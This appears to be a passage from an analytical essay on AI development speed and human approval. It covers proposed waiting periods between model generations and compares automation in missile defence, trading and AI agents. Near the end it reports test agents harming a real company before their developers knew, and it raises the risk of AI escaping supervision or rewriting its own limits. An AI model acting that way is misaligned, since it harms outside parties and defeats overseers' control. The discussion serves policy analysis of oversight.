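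On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out principles for a law, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He recommended that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic promised to wait 14 days. The company also delayed the main training of its next model from November to January. Smaller experiments continue during the pause, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

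The mathematician Olle Häggström finds the 14 days absurdly short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes for argument's sake that six more generations of models separate the start of runaway self-improvement from dangerous capabilities. If each generation has to help build the next, the waiting periods would have these effects:

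| Waiting period | Most generations possible in a year | Longest total delay over six generations |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 | 84 days |
| 60 days | 6 | 360 days |
| 90 days | 4 | 540 days |

The real delays would be shorter, because older models and human researchers could keep working during the wait. In September, Amodei had hoped to gain "even an extra year or two". The waiting period he recommends for everyone could come close to that, but the one his company has adopted could not. A fixed wait is useful in that it matters little while each new model takes many months, but matters more as development speeds up.

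Another disagreement is whether a slowdown within one country can work. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) therefore proposes pausing AI research as soon as possible while trying to negotiate an international deal, and resuming slowly if that fails. Amodei calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Both accept that the length of a safe delay depends on what rivals do, but they disagree about how long it would take to make AI safe enough and whether China would agree to a deal.

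David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, objects that large companies could afford to follow Amodei's rules while smaller ones could not. Safety advocates reply, according to Ya Libnan, that small models anyone can download and change carry their own risks. This creates a practical dilemma for a slowdown, because an agreement among a few large companies is easier to enforce but leaves out everyone else who might catch up.

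Some of the proposals would create approval at a higher level. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes Amodei's idea of checkpoints, where a model that reaches a certain capability could not advance or be used without evidence that it is safe. If people judged that evidence, this would be approval in the strict sense, because the model could not proceed until they agreed. A government power to block a release would be closer to a veto.

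The events of 2026 count against the claim that nobody in a race will hold back. They also show how limited restraint can be without a law. The companies themselves decided when each pause would end, and several pauses followed incidents that had made the danger hard to ignore. The pauses also did not restore human approval of agents' actions. Anthropic described its pause of riskier training in the same month that it made automatic approval the default in Claude Code.

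### Where each premise holds

The entries below are judgements based on the cases in the earlier sections.

| Field | 1. Too fast to review | 2. Waiting loses | 3. No affordable alternative | 4. Rule-makers give way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close-range missile defence (Phalanx) | Holds | Holds: hard deadline | Holds | Holds: navies accept preset limits |
| Longer-range air defence (Patriot) | Holds for large missile attacks | Holds for missiles, less for aircraft | Partly: crews can approve fire at aircraft | Mixed: approval went, then came back |
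| Nuclear launch | Partly: leaders have minutes | Fails if forces can retaliate later | Fails: surviving forces give leaders time | Fails so far |
| High-frequency trading | Holds | Holds: race deadline | Holds: even proposed slower auctions are too fast | Untested: no general rule required approval |
| Cyber containment | Holds against the fastest intruders | Depends on the machine and the intruder | Fails for many important servers | Mixed: defaults changed, but customers can restore approval |
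| AI agents doing ordinary work | Holds for actions, less often for plans | Mostly fails: only a cost of waiting | Mostly fails | Mixed |

The close-range gun is the only case where all four premises hold. An agent that repairs a website may also act faster than people can review its actions, but waiting for approval rarely ruins the repair. An agent that fights an intruder or directs a swarm of drones is in a situation much closer to the gun's.

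### What the choice of cases hides

We can't tell from these fields how often automation displaces human approval, because people write about them because of how they turned out. High-frequency trading is famous because machines took over, the Patriot shootdowns are famous because automation went wrong, and nuclear launch is included here because human approval survived. Gwern's examples have a similar bias, since machines won in both trading and chess.

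Suppose machines became faster than people in 100 fields, and human approval disappeared from 20 of them. Someone who collected only well-known cases of automation might find 15 of the 20 and none of the other 80. Judging from those 15, they would think approval always disappears when machines become faster, when it did so in only one field in five. Adding a few cases in which approval survived would not correct the estimate, because those would be hand-picked too.

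A fair count would start by listing the fields in which machines had become faster than people, before checking what had happened to human approval in each. The list would include some undramatic cases. On most airliners, the collision-avoidance system tells the pilots to climb or descend within seconds, but the pilots still fly the manoeuvre, so the system's speed has not led to full automation. Nuclear reactors shut themselves down automatically in an emergency, even though no rival would gain from a delay.

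There is a similar problem within each field, because a trading firm that insisted on human approval and closed in 2005 leaves little record, as does a Patriot crew that correctly vetoed a launch. The cases are good evidence of how approval fails and what can replace it, but we can infer little from them about how likely speed is to remove approval in a field that has not yet been automated, such as most of the work now passing to AI agents.

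### Losing approval of actions and losing approval of goals

People who no longer approve each action may still decide what the machine is for, what it may act on and when it must stop. Scharre compares them to coaches on the sidelines, who can change the guidance but cannot intervene in each move. Drexler leaves people a similar role, in which they guide and monitor. Writing good limits takes days. The argument from speed applies to that work only if the limits have to change as fast as the machine acts.

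In a war between swarms, limits set in advance may no longer suit the enemy. Drexler thinks events that demand sudden, large changes of strategy will be rare, and that leaders could approve strategies with "great flexibility" for extraordinary circumstances. But limits flexible enough for every emergency would barely restrict the machine. A commander who writes "respond as necessary", for example, has approved the goal and left nearly every other decision to the machine.

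It could also happen in AI research. Drexler argued that research on basic AI technology need not affect the outside world directly, so people could supervise it from outside the loop without slowing it down. But in the Hugging Face attack, agents in a test harmed a real company before OpenAI knew they were involved. Outside supervision therefore has to be fast enough to stop an escape. If each new model also arrives before people have understood the last one, they will be setting limits for a system they have not had time to examine. A waiting period between models is meant to give them that time.

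People who lose the power to approve individual actions can usually regain it if they still control the system's limits. The Air Force stopped Patriot crews from firing without permission with just an order, and a company can turn Claude Code's manual mode back on. If an AI system could rewrite its own limits, or if people approved whatever limits it proposed without understanding them, such an order might no longer work.
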